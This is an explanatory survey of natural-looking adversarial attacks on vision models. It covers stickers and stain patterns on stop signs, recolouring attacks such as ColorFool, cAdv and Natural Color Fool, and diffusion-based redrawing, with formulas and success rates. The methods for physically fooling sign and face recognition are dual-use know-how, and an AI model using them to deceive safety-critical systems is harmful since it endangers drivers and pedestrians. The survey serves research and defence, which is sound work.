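# Recolouring, restyling and camouflage as natural-looking attacks on vision models

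## What is a natural-looking attack on a vision model?

A natural-looking attack on a vision model is a deliberate change to a picture or a real object that causes the model to make an error but looks ordinary to people. The change can be large, such as a wall repainted from beige to blue, a stain on a road sign or a busy print on a shirt. These attacks matter because software uses camera images to steer cars and recognise faces, and a person who glances at the same scene may see no reason to step in.

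*Adversarial Camouflage* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) opens with a stop sign altered by a computed pattern that looks like a stain. Other versions of the pattern look like snow and discolouration. A driver would still recognise the stop sign, but the model classified it as some other object with high confidence.

That model was an image classifier. A classifier takes in a whole picture and outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list, and its answer is the most likely label. An object detector also locates the objects in a scene, drawing a box around each one and labelling it. The difference matters for attacks on real objects such as road signs, because somebody has to crop the sign out of the scene before a sign classifier can label it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers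 on a stop sign and got a classifier to label it "Speed Limit 45" in every photo of a stationary test. They had controlled the cropping by hand, and the average success rate fell to 70% when the crops were partly random.

Both signs are adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets them wrong while a person would still give the right answer. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use the term more widely, for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it started as an ordinary picture. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) adds that the change need not be imperceptible. Otherwise nobody could make an adversarial example for a human, since changing what people answer means changing what they see.

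### How an attacker searches for a change

Training a classifier means adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters, so as to lower a loss, a score that is high when the model gives the true label a low probability. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the picture so as to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem like this:

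$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)$$

Here x is the original picture, y its true label, θ the parameters and L the loss. The change δ contains one number for each colour value of each pixel, and S is the set of changes the attacker may use. The attacker usually solves the problem by computing the gradient, which gives the direction that raises the loss for each colour value. The attacker then takes a small step in that direction, brings δ back into S if it has left, and repeats.

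Most early work made S very small. A digital photo normally stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A norm-bounded attack limits the size of the change, most often by capping the largest change to any single number (the "max norm", written ℓ∞). With a limit of 8, an orange pixel at (200, 120, 40) can change to anything between (192, 112, 32) and (208, 128, 48), a difference that is hard to see. Repainting a beige wall from (210, 190, 160) to a blue (120, 150, 210) changes the red value by 90, so no attack with a limit of 8 can do it.

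Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small changes work because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a model multiplies each input number by a weight and sums the results. If there are n inputs, the weights have average size m, and the attacker shifts every input by ε in whichever direction helps, the sum moves by ε × m × n. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers. With weights of average size 0.01 and a limit of 8/255, the sum moves by about 47, although no input changes by more than about 3% of its range. Real networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like sums for the effect to carry over. In their demonstration on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, a change the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to alter the label.

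The formula also leads to a defence called adversarial training, in which a developer runs the attack while the model is learning and trains it to label the attacked pictures correctly. Mądry and colleagues used it to train a network that reached 46% accuracy under strong attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. This training protects against changes inside S, which do not include repainting a wall.

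Attackers differ in their goals and in what they know. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong answer, which is harder. An attack's success rate is the share of attacked pictures or trials in which the model errs as intended. A sticker that Eykholt and colleagues put on a coffee mug had a targeted success rate of 71.4%, the share of test photos in which the classifier answered "cash machine" as they intended. Its untargeted success rate was 100%, because the classifier was wrong in every photo. Papers also differ in which pictures they count. Eykholt and colleagues counted only photos for which the classifier had correctly identified the clean object from the same distance and angle.

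In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the internals of the victim model (the one the attack aims to fool) and can compute its gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, perhaps for a limited number of queries. The attacker can then try transfer, which means building the attack on their own model and hoping it also works on the victim. It often does, though less well than on the model it was built for. In a test by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network for recognising handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of pictures made to fool it, and 40.9% of pictures made to fool a second network that had gone through adversarial training. Some experiments fall between white-box and black-box. Duan and colleagues, for example, built their attacks on one network and tested them on a separately trained network of the same design.

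### From small changes to plausible ones

A norm-bounded attack works best when the attacker can give the file directly to the model, because printing and photographing the image can undo the attack. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed attacked pictures, photographed them with a phone and measured how many attacks this undid. More finely tuned attacks were undone more often. At a limit of 8, the process undid 33% of single-step attacks, 52% of attacks made in many small steps and 86% of attacks that steered towards the label the model scored as least likely. Attacks with a higher limit survived more often. For the single-step attack, printing and photographing undid 61% at a limit of 2 and only 12.5% at a limit of 16.

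Many attacks did survive, and Kurakin and colleagues presented that as their main finding. But they took the photos indoors, in normal light, with the phone pointing more or less straight at the page. A car camera records a sign from a changing distance and angle, in any weather. Eykholt and colleagues add that a sensor may not register a very faint change, printers cannot reproduce every colour, and an attacker who can alter a sign cannot control the background behind it.

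Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found a way to make attacks keep working when viewing conditions change. At each step of the search, they simulated many random views of the object, with different angles, distances and lighting, and looked for one change that worked on average across all of them. A vision model classified a 3D-printed turtle made this way as "rifle" in 82 of 100 photos, and as "turtle" in 2. A wider range of conditions generally needs a larger change, which is easier to see. In their simulations, the average colour change per pixel was about a hundred times larger for 3D objects than for flat pictures.

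Duan and colleagues found the same trade-off when they printed norm-bounded patterns for comparison. They needed a limit of 128 to get a tree's bark classified as a street sign, and on a jersey even 128 was not enough. A limit of 128 lets a mid-grey pixel turn black or white, so it is too loose to keep a pattern from being noticed.

An unrestricted attack has no limit on the size of the pixel change and relies on the change looking plausible, which suits cases where the change has to be visible. A recolouring attack, which some papers call semantic colorization, is an unrestricted attack that alters colours but leaves shapes in place. Adversarial camouflage is a pattern on a physical object, or in an image of one, made to mislead a model while looking ordinary to people. AdvCam, the method behind the stained stop sign, is one example. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that covers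 part of a scene or object and misleads a model. Some patches look natural, but many are garish.

Without the limit, someone has to decide whether the altered picture still shows a stop sign. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture, provided that every human judge agreed it was clearly a bird or clearly a bicycle. A defending model could decline to answer, but a single confident mistake would defeat it. The judges did not have to consider whether the picture looked untouched.

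### Two ways to write down a colour

Repainting a wall changes its red, green and blue values all at once, which makes them awkward for describing the change. Recolouring attacks therefore often use other colour coordinates.

HSV stands for hue, saturation and value. Hue is an angle on a colour circle, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Saturation runs from grey to vivid, and value is the largest of the three RGB numbers. The dull red (200, 100, 100) has hue 0°, saturation 50% and value 200. Changing only the hue, to 240°, gives (100, 100, 200), a dull blue. The hue-and-saturation shift, a 2018 attack by Hossein Hosseini and Radha Poovendran, changes hue and saturation but keeps value fixed. Later papers call it SemanticAdv or SemAdv, but an unrelated attack that edits faces is also named SemanticAdv.

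Colours with the same value can differ in apparent brightness. Pure yellow and pure blue both have the highest possible value, but yellow looks far lighter. Lab (in full, CIELAB) represents apparent brightness better. It has one number for lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, a second that runs from green to red, and a third that runs from blue to yellow. Pure yellow has a lightness of about 97 and pure blue about 32. The designers of Lab wanted equal distances between colours to look like equal differences. This holds only roughly, and least well among blues. Athalye and colleagues used Lab distance to approximate how different two pictures look to a person, and kept it low while searching for attacks.

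### What "natural" can mean

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, found that papers on unrestricted attacks were vague about what such an attack has to achieve, and proposed a formal definition. It starts from an original picture x that has exactly one correct label, which the model gets right. The attacker turns x into x′ by some method that no pixel norm limits. Then x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if three things hold:

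- People keep the label: the label that human annotators most often give x′ is the one they most often give x.
- The model errs: its answer for x′ differs from that label.
- People rate x′ about as unmodified as real pictures: |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ, where R is a person's rating of how modified a picture looks, E is the average and Δ is a tolerance.

In their own study, ratings ran from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), with a tolerance of 0.2. If real photos average 0.9, attacked ones must average at least 0.7. Because the test compares averages, an attack can still pass if a few of its pictures look obviously modified. Attacked pictures are also judged against the collection that the originals came from. ImageNet, the large labelled photo set used in much of this work, contains many old, low-resolution, badly lit pictures, so an attacked picture may be of equally low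 quality. The definition excludes pictures that an attacker generates from scratch, since those have no original to compare with.

None of the six attacks in the study met this strict standard. They still count as "unrestricted" in ordinary usage, because most authors apply the word to any attack that drops the pixel limit and is meant to look plausible.

Authors also use "natural" to mean quite different things. They may mean that a viewer could not tell the original and altered pictures apart side by side, which is what norm-bounded attacks aim for. Changing a beige wall to blue clearly fails this test.

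Or they may mean that the altered picture would pass as a real photo with no original beside it. The blue wall might well pass, since walls come in many colours, but a blue face would not. Fazlija and colleagues test this claim in their rating condition. They call altered pictures imperceptible if people cannot tell them from unaltered ones, even where the change would be obvious next to the original.

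Checking whether a picture looks like an unedited photo is of little use for a physical object, because a photo of a stop sign with stickers on it is a real photo. The sign itself has to look unsuspicious where it stands. Eykholt and colleagues therefore shaped their stickers like graffiti, aiming for a pattern that was "visible, but inconspicuous", one that people can see but don't find suspicious. Evidence that a photo looks unedited does not show that the object in it looks normal, or vice versa. When Duan and colleagues asked people whether a picture was "natural and realistic", a yes could have meant either.

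An attack may not need to look natural. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The stream can have strange cropping or a wide border, because viewers will tolerate these to see the fight. It matters more that stickers on a stop sign look natural, because people who notice them might report them or peel them off.

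## How can changing only the colours of a photo make a model misread it?

Turning a green car purple in a photo may make a classifier label it as something else, even though people still see a car. A recolouring attack searches for colours that have this effect. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the new colours. Some draw them at random, some follow the victim model's gradient, and one copies them from photos of real scenes.

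### One random shift for the whole photo

The hue-and-saturation shift is the simplest method. When people name an unfamiliar object, they rely more on its shape than on its size or texture, a tendency that psychologists call the shape bias. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, reasoned that people should therefore recognise an object in unusual colours, and that a good classifier ought to as well. Their attack converts the photo to HSV and changes it like this:

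$$x^*_H = (x_H + \delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad x^*_S = \mathrm{clip}(x_S + \delta_S,\, 0,\, 1), \qquad x^*_V = x_V$$

Hue here runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0° to 360°. "Mod 1" wraps hues above 1 back around from 0, and "clip" keeps saturation between 0 and 1. The shifts δ_H and δ_S are single numbers applied to every pixel, and value doesn't change.

The dull red (200, 100, 100) has hue 0 and saturation 0.5. Adding one third to its hue and 0.25 to its saturation turns it into a vivid green, (50, 200, 50). The same shifts turn a grey pixel, (120, 120, 120), which has saturation 0, into a greenish grey, (90, 120, 90). An attacker could also shift each pixel's hue and saturation separately, but Hosseini and Poovendran ruled this out because it would leave visible noise.

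The search needs only the model's label, not its gradients, so it works in a black-box setting. On each try, the program draws a hue shift from anywhere on the colour circle and a saturation shift between −i/1000 and +i/1000, where i is the number of tries so far. The first try therefore changes only the hue, and after 500 tries the saturation can shift by up to 0.5. The saturation range starts at zero and widens slowly because large shifts make a photo look grey or garish. The program stops when the label changes or after 1,000 tries.

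On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, the standard classifier VGG16 labelled 93.6% of unaltered test photos correctly, but only 5.7% of the recoloured ones. A single random change of hue was enough to cause an error on more than 14% of photos. Targeted attacks succeeded in 35.4% of attempts, so an attacker could get the average photo misclassified as about three of the nine wrong labels. The attacker has only two numbers to vary, which limits the range of possible results.

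The same two numbers apply to everything in the photo, so a shift that gives a wall a believable new colour may also turn a face green.

### ColorFool: rules for skin, plants, water and sky

Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, kept the random search but added rules for the parts of a photo where people would notice an odd colour. The attack works like this:

1. A segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a kind of object or surface, divides the photo into regions. The network distinguishes 150 kinds, learned from a collection of labelled scenes called ADE20K.
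2. The program converts the photo to Lab. It will change only the two colour channels, a (green to red) and b (blue to yellow), and never the lightness.
3. It leaves people unchanged. For vegetation, water and sky, it draws random shifts from ranges that keep the region in a natural part of the colour space.
4. For everything else, it draws shifts from the whole range of a and b.
5. It multiplies all the shifts by n/N, where n is the number of the current trial and N is the maximum number of trials.
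6. It converts the photo back to RGB and shows it to the classifier. If the label has not changed, it returns to step 3 and draws new shifts.

The scaling in step 5 makes colour shifts smaller in earlier trials. With a maximum of 1,000 trials, a drawn shift of −60 becomes −6 on trial 100 and −54 on trial 900. An image that is easy to attack therefore usually ends up only mildly recoloured.

The ranges in step 3 depend on the colours already in the region. Let l and u be the lowest and highest values that a channel takes there. For vegetation, the allowed shifts are:

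$$N^a \in [-128 - l^a,\; -u^a], \qquad N^b \in [-l^b,\; 127 - u^b]$$

Suppose the a values in a lawn run from −40 to −10 and the b values from 10 to 40. The program can then shift a by −88 to +10. A shift of −88 takes the greenest pixel to −128, the end of the scale, and a shift of +10 takes the least green pixel to 0, which is neutral. The program can shift b by −10 to +87, which keeps b between 0 and 127. The lawn therefore stays on the green and yellow side of the colour space whatever shifts the program draws. For water and sky, the rule keeps both a and b at or below zero, which is the green and blue side.

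Shahin Shamsabadi and his co-authors took these ranges from research on colouring black-and-white pictures, in which people had suggested colours for grey objects. The ranges describe typical colours, so they suit some photos badly. Autumn leaves might have values of a from 20 to 50. The formula then allows shifts from −148 to −50, and even the smallest of these, at full strength, would turn most of the leaves green. The rule for sky would similarly change the colours of a sunset. The ranges also allow extreme colours. A lawn pushed towards a = −128 and b = 127 would be far more vivid than real grass.

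Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the attack on 3,000 ImageNet photos, three from each class. They altered the photos to fool ResNet-50, a classifier with 50 layers, then tested the same images on ResNet-18, a smaller relative, and AlexNet, an older network of a different design. Their success rate is the share of all photos for which the classifier's top answer changes, whether or not the original answer was right. The table also includes an attack that Kurakin and colleagues used, which alters the image in many small steps, and a version of ColorFool without the region rules.

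| Attack, built on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | AlexNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norm-bounded, many small steps | 87.3% | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| Hue-and-saturation shift | 88.9% | 54.0% | 76.9% |
| ColorFool without region rules | 94.8% | 36.2% | 60.8% |
| ColorFool | 91.7% | 34.8% | 59.2% |

The region rules weakened the attack only slightly. Not recolouring people and keeping plants, water and sky within their colour ranges lowered success on ResNet-50 by about three percentage points, and transfer to other models by less than two. Recolouring walls, furniture, vehicles and clothes is apparently enough for the attack to work.

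All three recolouring attacks transferred much better than the norm-bounded attack. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues suggest that an attack made in many gradient steps overfits the classifier it was built on, while random colour changes do not. The hue-and-saturation shift transferred best, which they attribute to its large changes across the whole photo, including the regions that ColorFool protects.

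Transfer also depends heavily on which model the images were built on and which one they are tested on. ColorFool images built on AlexNet changed AlexNet's answer in 99.5% of cases but ResNet-50's in only 11.4%. AlexNet is the weaker classifier, with 51.7% accuracy on the unaltered photos against 72.6% for ResNet-50, so small changes tend to be enough to mislead it but not a stronger network. Measuring transfer only to AlexNet would therefore make the attack look more dangerous than it is.

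ColorFool changes colours at random, but when Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues ran it 500 times on each of 13 photos, most runs for a given photo ended in the same wrong label.

They also tried the attack on photos of 60 kinds of private scene, taken from a 2018 competition on stopping software from inferring sensitive information from pictures. The attack was built on ResNet-50 and changed that network's answer for 95.9% of these photos. Here the "attacker" could be the photo's owner, who wants to share it without software working out where it was taken.

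### cAdv: steering a network that colours photos

ColorFool's rules come from people's judgement about which surfaces matter. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a colorization network, a model trained on many photos to colour in black-and-white ones. Its attack, cAdv, removes a photo's colours and has the network recolour it.

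The colorization network takes three inputs: the lightness channel of the photo, a set of colour hints, and a mask that gives the position of each hint. A red hint on an umbrella, for example, leads the network to paint the umbrella red up to its edges. The attacker looks for hints and positions that lead to a misleading picture:

$$M^*, H^* = \arg\min_{M,\,H} \; J\big(F(C(X_L, H, M)),\; t\big)$$

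X_L is the lightness channel, H the hints, M the mask and C the colorization network. F is the victim model, t the wrong label the attacker wants, and J a loss that is low when F gives t a high probability. cAdv computes the gradient of J back through the victim and then the colorization network, adjusts the hints and mask slightly, and repeats until the victim outputs t and its confidence has settled. It is a white-box attack because it needs the victim's gradients.

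Bhattad and colleagues also tried keeping the hints fixed and changing the colorization network's parameters instead. This made the search easier, but the colours became unrealistic because nothing held the network to what it had learned about natural colours. When the parameters are fixed, the attacker can only choose among pictures that the trained network can produce.

Even so, large changes in the wrong place look odd. Roads are nearly always grey, while umbrellas vary. To tell such regions apart, cAdv uses the colorization network's uncertainty. For each pixel, the network computes a probability for every possible colour, and the entropy of these probabilities measures how spread out they are:

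$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If the network gives a road pixel a 90% chance of being grey and a 10% chance of being brown, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. If it gives an umbrella pixel an equal chance of being any of eight colours, the entropy is 3 bits.

Before the attack starts, the program smooths the photo's colours, sorts the pixels into eight clusters of similar colour and averages the entropy within each cluster. It then takes hints with the original colours from the k clusters with the lowest entropy. These hints keep the road close to grey, and most of the recolouring happens where the network was unsure. The clusters depend only on colour, so a grey coat may share a cluster with the road.

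The attacker can make the result more realistic by using more hints or a higher k, but this leaves less room for misleading colours. As k rose from 1 to 8, human raters found the images slightly more realistic, but the share of attacked images that still fooled the model after JPEG compression fell from 52% to 38%. But with 500 hints, the result often looks worse, because the search has to fit misleading colours around hundreds of fixed patches. Bhattad and colleagues settled on 50 hints and k = 4.

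With these settings, cAdv got ResNet-50 to give the chosen wrong label for 99.8% of photos from ten ImageNet classes. The same images fooled two classifiers of other designs, DenseNet-121 in 28.6% of cases and VGG19 in 31.0%, compared with 17.3% and 13.0% for a norm-bounded attack. The hue-and-saturation shift produced a chosen label for only 1.2% of ImageNet photos. ImageNet has many more possible wrong labels than CIFAR-10, and shifting hue and saturation by two random amounts is unlikely to produce a particular one.

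cAdv also works on models that write captions. In one example, Bhattad and colleagues recoloured a street photo so that the words "stop sign" in its caption became "cat sitting". They also managed to change just the second word of a caption to "dog" and keep the rest. An attack on the whole caption can succeed with any nonsense, so changing one word takes more precise control.

### One rule for every pixel

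cAdv can paint two patches of the same grey in different colours. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, required the opposite. In their attack, ReColorAdv, a single function maps each old colour to a new one, so pixels that matched before still match afterwards. The attack can turn every red in a photo into a lighter red, but it cannot lighten one red car and leave an identical one next to it. Shading and edges survive because neighbouring colours move together, and Laidlaw and Feizi argue that people tolerate a larger change for this reason.

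The function uses a grid over the colour space, with 25 points along each of the red, green and blue axes, or 15,625 in all. Each grid point stores a new colour, and a colour that falls between points becomes a weighted average of the colours stored at the eight surrounding points. The attacker adjusts the stored colours by following the victim model's gradient. The attacker can therefore change about 47,000 numbers, compared with two for the hue-and-saturation shift.

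ReColorAdv uses two restrictions to keep the result plausible. It can't move any red, green or blue value at a grid point by more than a tenth of its range, which is about 25 on the scale from 0 to 255. An extra term in the loss penalises neighbouring colours that move in different directions, so if green becomes lighter, yellow-green should too. The limit of 25 is about three times the usual 8 but still too small to repaint a beige wall blue, so ReColorAdv lies between norm-bounded attacks and unrestricted ones.

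Laidlaw and Feizi got better results in CIELUV, a colour space similar to Lab that also separates lightness from colour. The attack cut a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 photos from 92.2% to 5.9% in RGB and to 3.0% in CIELUV. The RGB version also left bright green blotches on one of their example photos. In CIELUV, a fine grid along the lightness axis sometimes let the attack turn the light parts of a white car green and its dark parts purple, so they used fewer grid points along that axis.

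Adversarial Colour Enhancement, a 2020 method by Zhengyu Zhao, Zhuoran Liu and Martha Larson, has far fewer numbers to adjust. It resembles the "curves" tool in a photo editor. Each of the red, green and blue channels gets its own curve, made of K straight pieces, that maps old values to new ones. Shahin Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, write the curve as:

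$$\Gamma(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{\lfloor v/s \rfloor} \Omega_i \;+\; \frac{v \bmod s}{s}\;\Omega_{\lceil v/s \rceil}$$

Here v is the old value, s is the width of each piece and Ω_i is how much the curve rises over piece i. With four pieces on a scale from 0 to 1, each piece is 0.25 wide. If every Ω_i is also 0.25, nothing changes: a value of 0.6 gets 0.25 + 0.25 from the first two pieces and 0.1 from part of the third. If the rises are instead 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, then 0.6 becomes 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.16 = 0.56, while 0.75 becomes 0.8. This curve slightly darkens mid-tones and brightens lighter tones.

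The attacker uses gradient descent to fit the rises Ω_i in the colour curves, minimising a loss with two parts. The first is the margin by which the correct label's score exceeds the highest score of any wrong label. The second is the sum of the squared differences between each Ω_i and 1/K, the value that leaves the photo unchanged. A larger weight on the second part keeps the colours closer to the original. Each curve treats all the pixels in its channel alike, so the whole photo changes as it would with an ordinary editing filter.

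*ALA* (2022) describes a similar attack that changes lightness instead of colour. It reports that following a gradient takes less computation than random search. To follow a gradient, the attacker needs a model whose gradient they can compute.

An attack can even keep a photo's original colours and just move them. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021) separated a photo's brightness from its colour, then shifted the colour by a small, different amount at each pixel. The result resembles a colour print with slightly misaligned inks. The change is hard to notice because the brightness stays in place, and people see most of a picture's fine detail in its brightness.

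This attack fooled a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 for 98.1% of photos, and for 88.8% when colours had to move less than one pixel in either direction. Aydin and colleagues first removed 1,467 of the 10,000 test photos because they contained too little colour for the attack to work with. Unlike most attacks here, theirs aims for changes that people would miss even with the original alongside.

### Colours copied from real scenes

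By 2022, attackers who knew a model's internals could alter almost any photo to fool it, but the altered photos often failed to fool other models. In *Natural Color Fool*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attributed this to the restrictions that earlier methods used to keep photos natural. ReColorAdv allows only small changes, cAdv keeps the colours of many regions fixed, and ColorFool relies on intuition about which regions are sensitive. Natural Color Fool allows large changes but takes the new colours from real scenes.

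Yuan and colleagues first built a library from ADE20K, the collection of labelled scenes that ColorFool's segmentation network was trained on. For each of 150 kinds of object or surface, the library has 20 colour distributions, each describing the mix of colours that such an object has in a real photo. Cars might have one distribution of mostly reds and another of silver and black.

To attack a photo, the program segments it and draws a distribution from the library for each kind of region. It combines these into one target distribution, in which each region counts in proportion to its area. It then recolours the photo so that its colours match the target overall:

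$$x' = T(x - \mu_x) + \mu_H$$

Here x is a pixel's colour in Lab, μ_x is the photo's average colour and μ_H is the target's. T is a 3×3 matrix that stretches and rotates the photo's colours so that they vary as much as the target's. With a single channel, T would be the target's spread divided by the photo's. Suppose the photo's b values average 10 with a spread of 5, and the target's average −20 with a spread of 10. Then T is 2, and a pixel with b = 15 moves to 2 × (15 − 10) − 20 = −10, from slightly yellow to slightly blue.

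The formula applies the same T and the same averages to every pixel, which weakens the link to real scenes. The program may have picked a realistic blue for the sky and a realistic red for a car, but the formula matches only the overall mix of colours, so the sky may not get the blue. Yuan and colleagues say that the replacement is approximate.

The rest of the method is a search on a substitute model that the attacker can inspect. The program tries 50 random targets and keeps the one that misleads the substitute most. It then improves T in 15 gradient steps, moving none of the nine numbers by more than 0.2. It repeats the whole process ten times and keeps the best result.

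The table shows the share of 1,000 photos that each model labelled wrongly. The altered images were built using ResNet-18 and tested on that network and three others. The first row, for unaltered photos, is the baseline. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, so its structure is quite different from that of the other three.

| Attack, built on ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
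| None (unaltered photos) | 16.1% | 11.4% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Hue-and-saturation shift | 93.4% | 46.9% | 37.0% | 22.2% |
| ReColorAdv | 98.6% | 39.9% | 38.1% | 17.3% |
| cAdv | 100.0% | 40.8% | 41.2% | 30.4% |
| ColorFool | 93.0% | 27.8% | 22.9% | 9.2% |
| Adversarial Colour Enhancement | 99.4% | 26.0% | 18.3% | 9.1% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.9% | 72.1% | 66.7% | 32.8% |

On ResNet-18 itself, every method succeeds more than 90% of the time, so the choice of colours hardly matters there, but it greatly affects how well an attack transfers to other models. ColorFool raises DeiT-S's error rate by only 3.4 percentage points, while Natural Color Fool raises it by 27. The crude hue-and-saturation shift does better than two more careful methods on every unseen model in the table. Methods that change the colours more tend to transfer better, but their images can be less convincing. In the study by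 Fazlija and colleagues, raters found Natural Color Fool's images the least convincing of the six attacks.

Yuan and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which mattered. With Inception-v3 as the substitute, the full attack made ResNet-18 misclassify 57.7% of photos. Without the gradient steps and the repeats, the rate was 43.8%. Without the library, it fell to about 25%, not far above the 16.1% for unaltered photos. The gradient steps can change T only slightly, so nearly all of the large colour change must come from the library.

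### Redrawing the photo with a diffusion model

Some newer attacks change the original shapes. They use a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. The model starts from pure noise and turns it into a new picture in many steps, usually guided by a text description. Many of these models work on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, which has far fewer numbers than the picture has pixels. A small change to the latent can alter a texture, an edge or a whole object in the finished picture.

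To attack an existing photo, the attacker first runs the generator in reverse to get a noisy latent from which it can approximately rebuild the photo. The attacker then alters this latent before the generator removes the noise. The generator produces a new version of the photo whose colours, textures and outlines may all have changed, so these unrestricted attacks are not recolouring attacks.

*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023) introduced DiffAttack, which also uses what the generator has learned about pictures. The generator's "cross-attention maps" record how strongly each word of the description relates to each part of the picture. DiffAttack changes the latent to disturb these maps. If the generator can no longer match the word "lizard" to the lizard, other models may also fail to recognise it, which should help the attack transfer. The generator's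 "self-attention maps" record how parts of the picture relate to one another, and DiffAttack keeps these close to the originals to preserve the layout.

AdvPP treats the attack as a matter of probability. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023) defines a probability for every possible picture x and then draws pictures at random according to it:

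$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \;\propto\; e^{-c_2 f(x,\,t)} \cdot e^{-c_1 D(x_0,\,x)}$$

The loss f is low when the victim gives x the target label t, D is the distance between x and the original photo x₀, and c₁ and c₂ set how much each counts. A picture is therefore likely if it fools the victim and stays close to the original. With both constants at 1, a picture with loss 1 and distance 2 is about 2.7 times as likely as one with loss 3 and distance 1, because e⁻³ is about 2.7 times e⁻⁴. The program samples pictures by repeatedly taking a gradient step towards higher probability and adding a little random noise.

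If D is an ordinary pixel distance, this is a familiar attack in different notation. But the second factor can be any probability distribution centred on the original. AdvPP uses either a generative model trained on altered copies of the photo that keep its meaning, or a general diffusion model tuned to the photo. A picture then counts as close to the original if it is a likely variation on the same subject, even if most of its pixels are different.

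ACA searches among the latents that correspond to realistic pictures, moving in whatever direction misleads the victim model. Dozens of cleaning steps turn a latent into a finished picture, and finding the gradient through all of them takes a lot of computation. ACA instead uses a shortcut called the skip gradient, which approximates the combined effect of the steps.

ACA's images can be very different from the original photos. *SCA* (2024), a later attack of the same kind, reports an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 11.0 decibels between the two, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 72 in each colour value on a scale from 0 to 255. Fazlija and colleagues write that ACA produces "entirely new images that only vaguely resemble their original".

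Changing only a photo's colours can fool a model more often than redrawing the photo. Fazlija and colleagues ran six attacks on the same 2,966 photos against an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Natural Color Fool succeeded on 92.2% of photos, DiffAttack on 45.2%, ACA on 42.8%, cAdv on 30.8%, the hue-and-saturation shift on 14.2% and AdvPP on 8.1%. The attacks used settings that the original papers had chosen for ordinary versions of the network, so other settings might change the order.

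New attacks have continued to use diffusion models. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) addresses the conflict between keeping the image similar to the original photo and fooling the target model. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) reuses AdvPP's formula, and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses it to train models to resist attacks. Attacks that change only colour have continued mainly as points of comparison. The newest one in the 2025 study by Fazlija and colleagues was Natural Color Fool, from 2022.

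## How can an attack be hidden in a stain, a texture or a sign's design?

A recolouring attack keeps the shapes already in the photo, but to put a rust stain on a stop sign, an attacker has to add something new and make it look like rust. Early methods used neural style transfer, which repaints a photo in the style of another picture. Newer ones use a text-to-image generator, which produces a picture from a written description.

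### How style transfer copies a texture

Style transfer uses a convolutional network, a kind of image classifier that processes a picture in layers. Each layer contains many filters, and each filter responds to one visual pattern and outputs a map of how strongly that pattern appears at each position. Filters in early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges or patches of orange, while those in later layers cover larger areas and respond to more complex patterns.

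Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, described a texture by which filters respond in the same places. For each layer they computed a table called a Gram matrix, which has an entry for every pair of filters:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}\,F_{jk}$$

F_ik is the response of filter i at position k. Suppose one filter responds to red, another responds to stripes, and a tiny picture has four positions. If both filters respond with (1, 0, 1, 0), the stripes are always on red, and the entry for the pair is 2. If the stripes filter responds with (0, 1, 0, 1), the picture has as much red and as many stripes as before, but never at the same position, and the entry is 0.

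Each entry sums over all positions, so shuffling the four positions doesn't change it. Matching Gram matrices therefore copies a texture but not its layout. Small arrangements are still copied, because a filter in a late layer covers a whole patch of the picture.

To make a new sample of a texture, Gatys and his co-authors started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the Gram matrices matched those of the original. The results were often almost indistinguishable from the source, but brick walls came out badly. *Neural Style Transfer* (2017), a review of the field, explains that a regular pattern depends on its spacing over long distances, which the Gram matrix discards.

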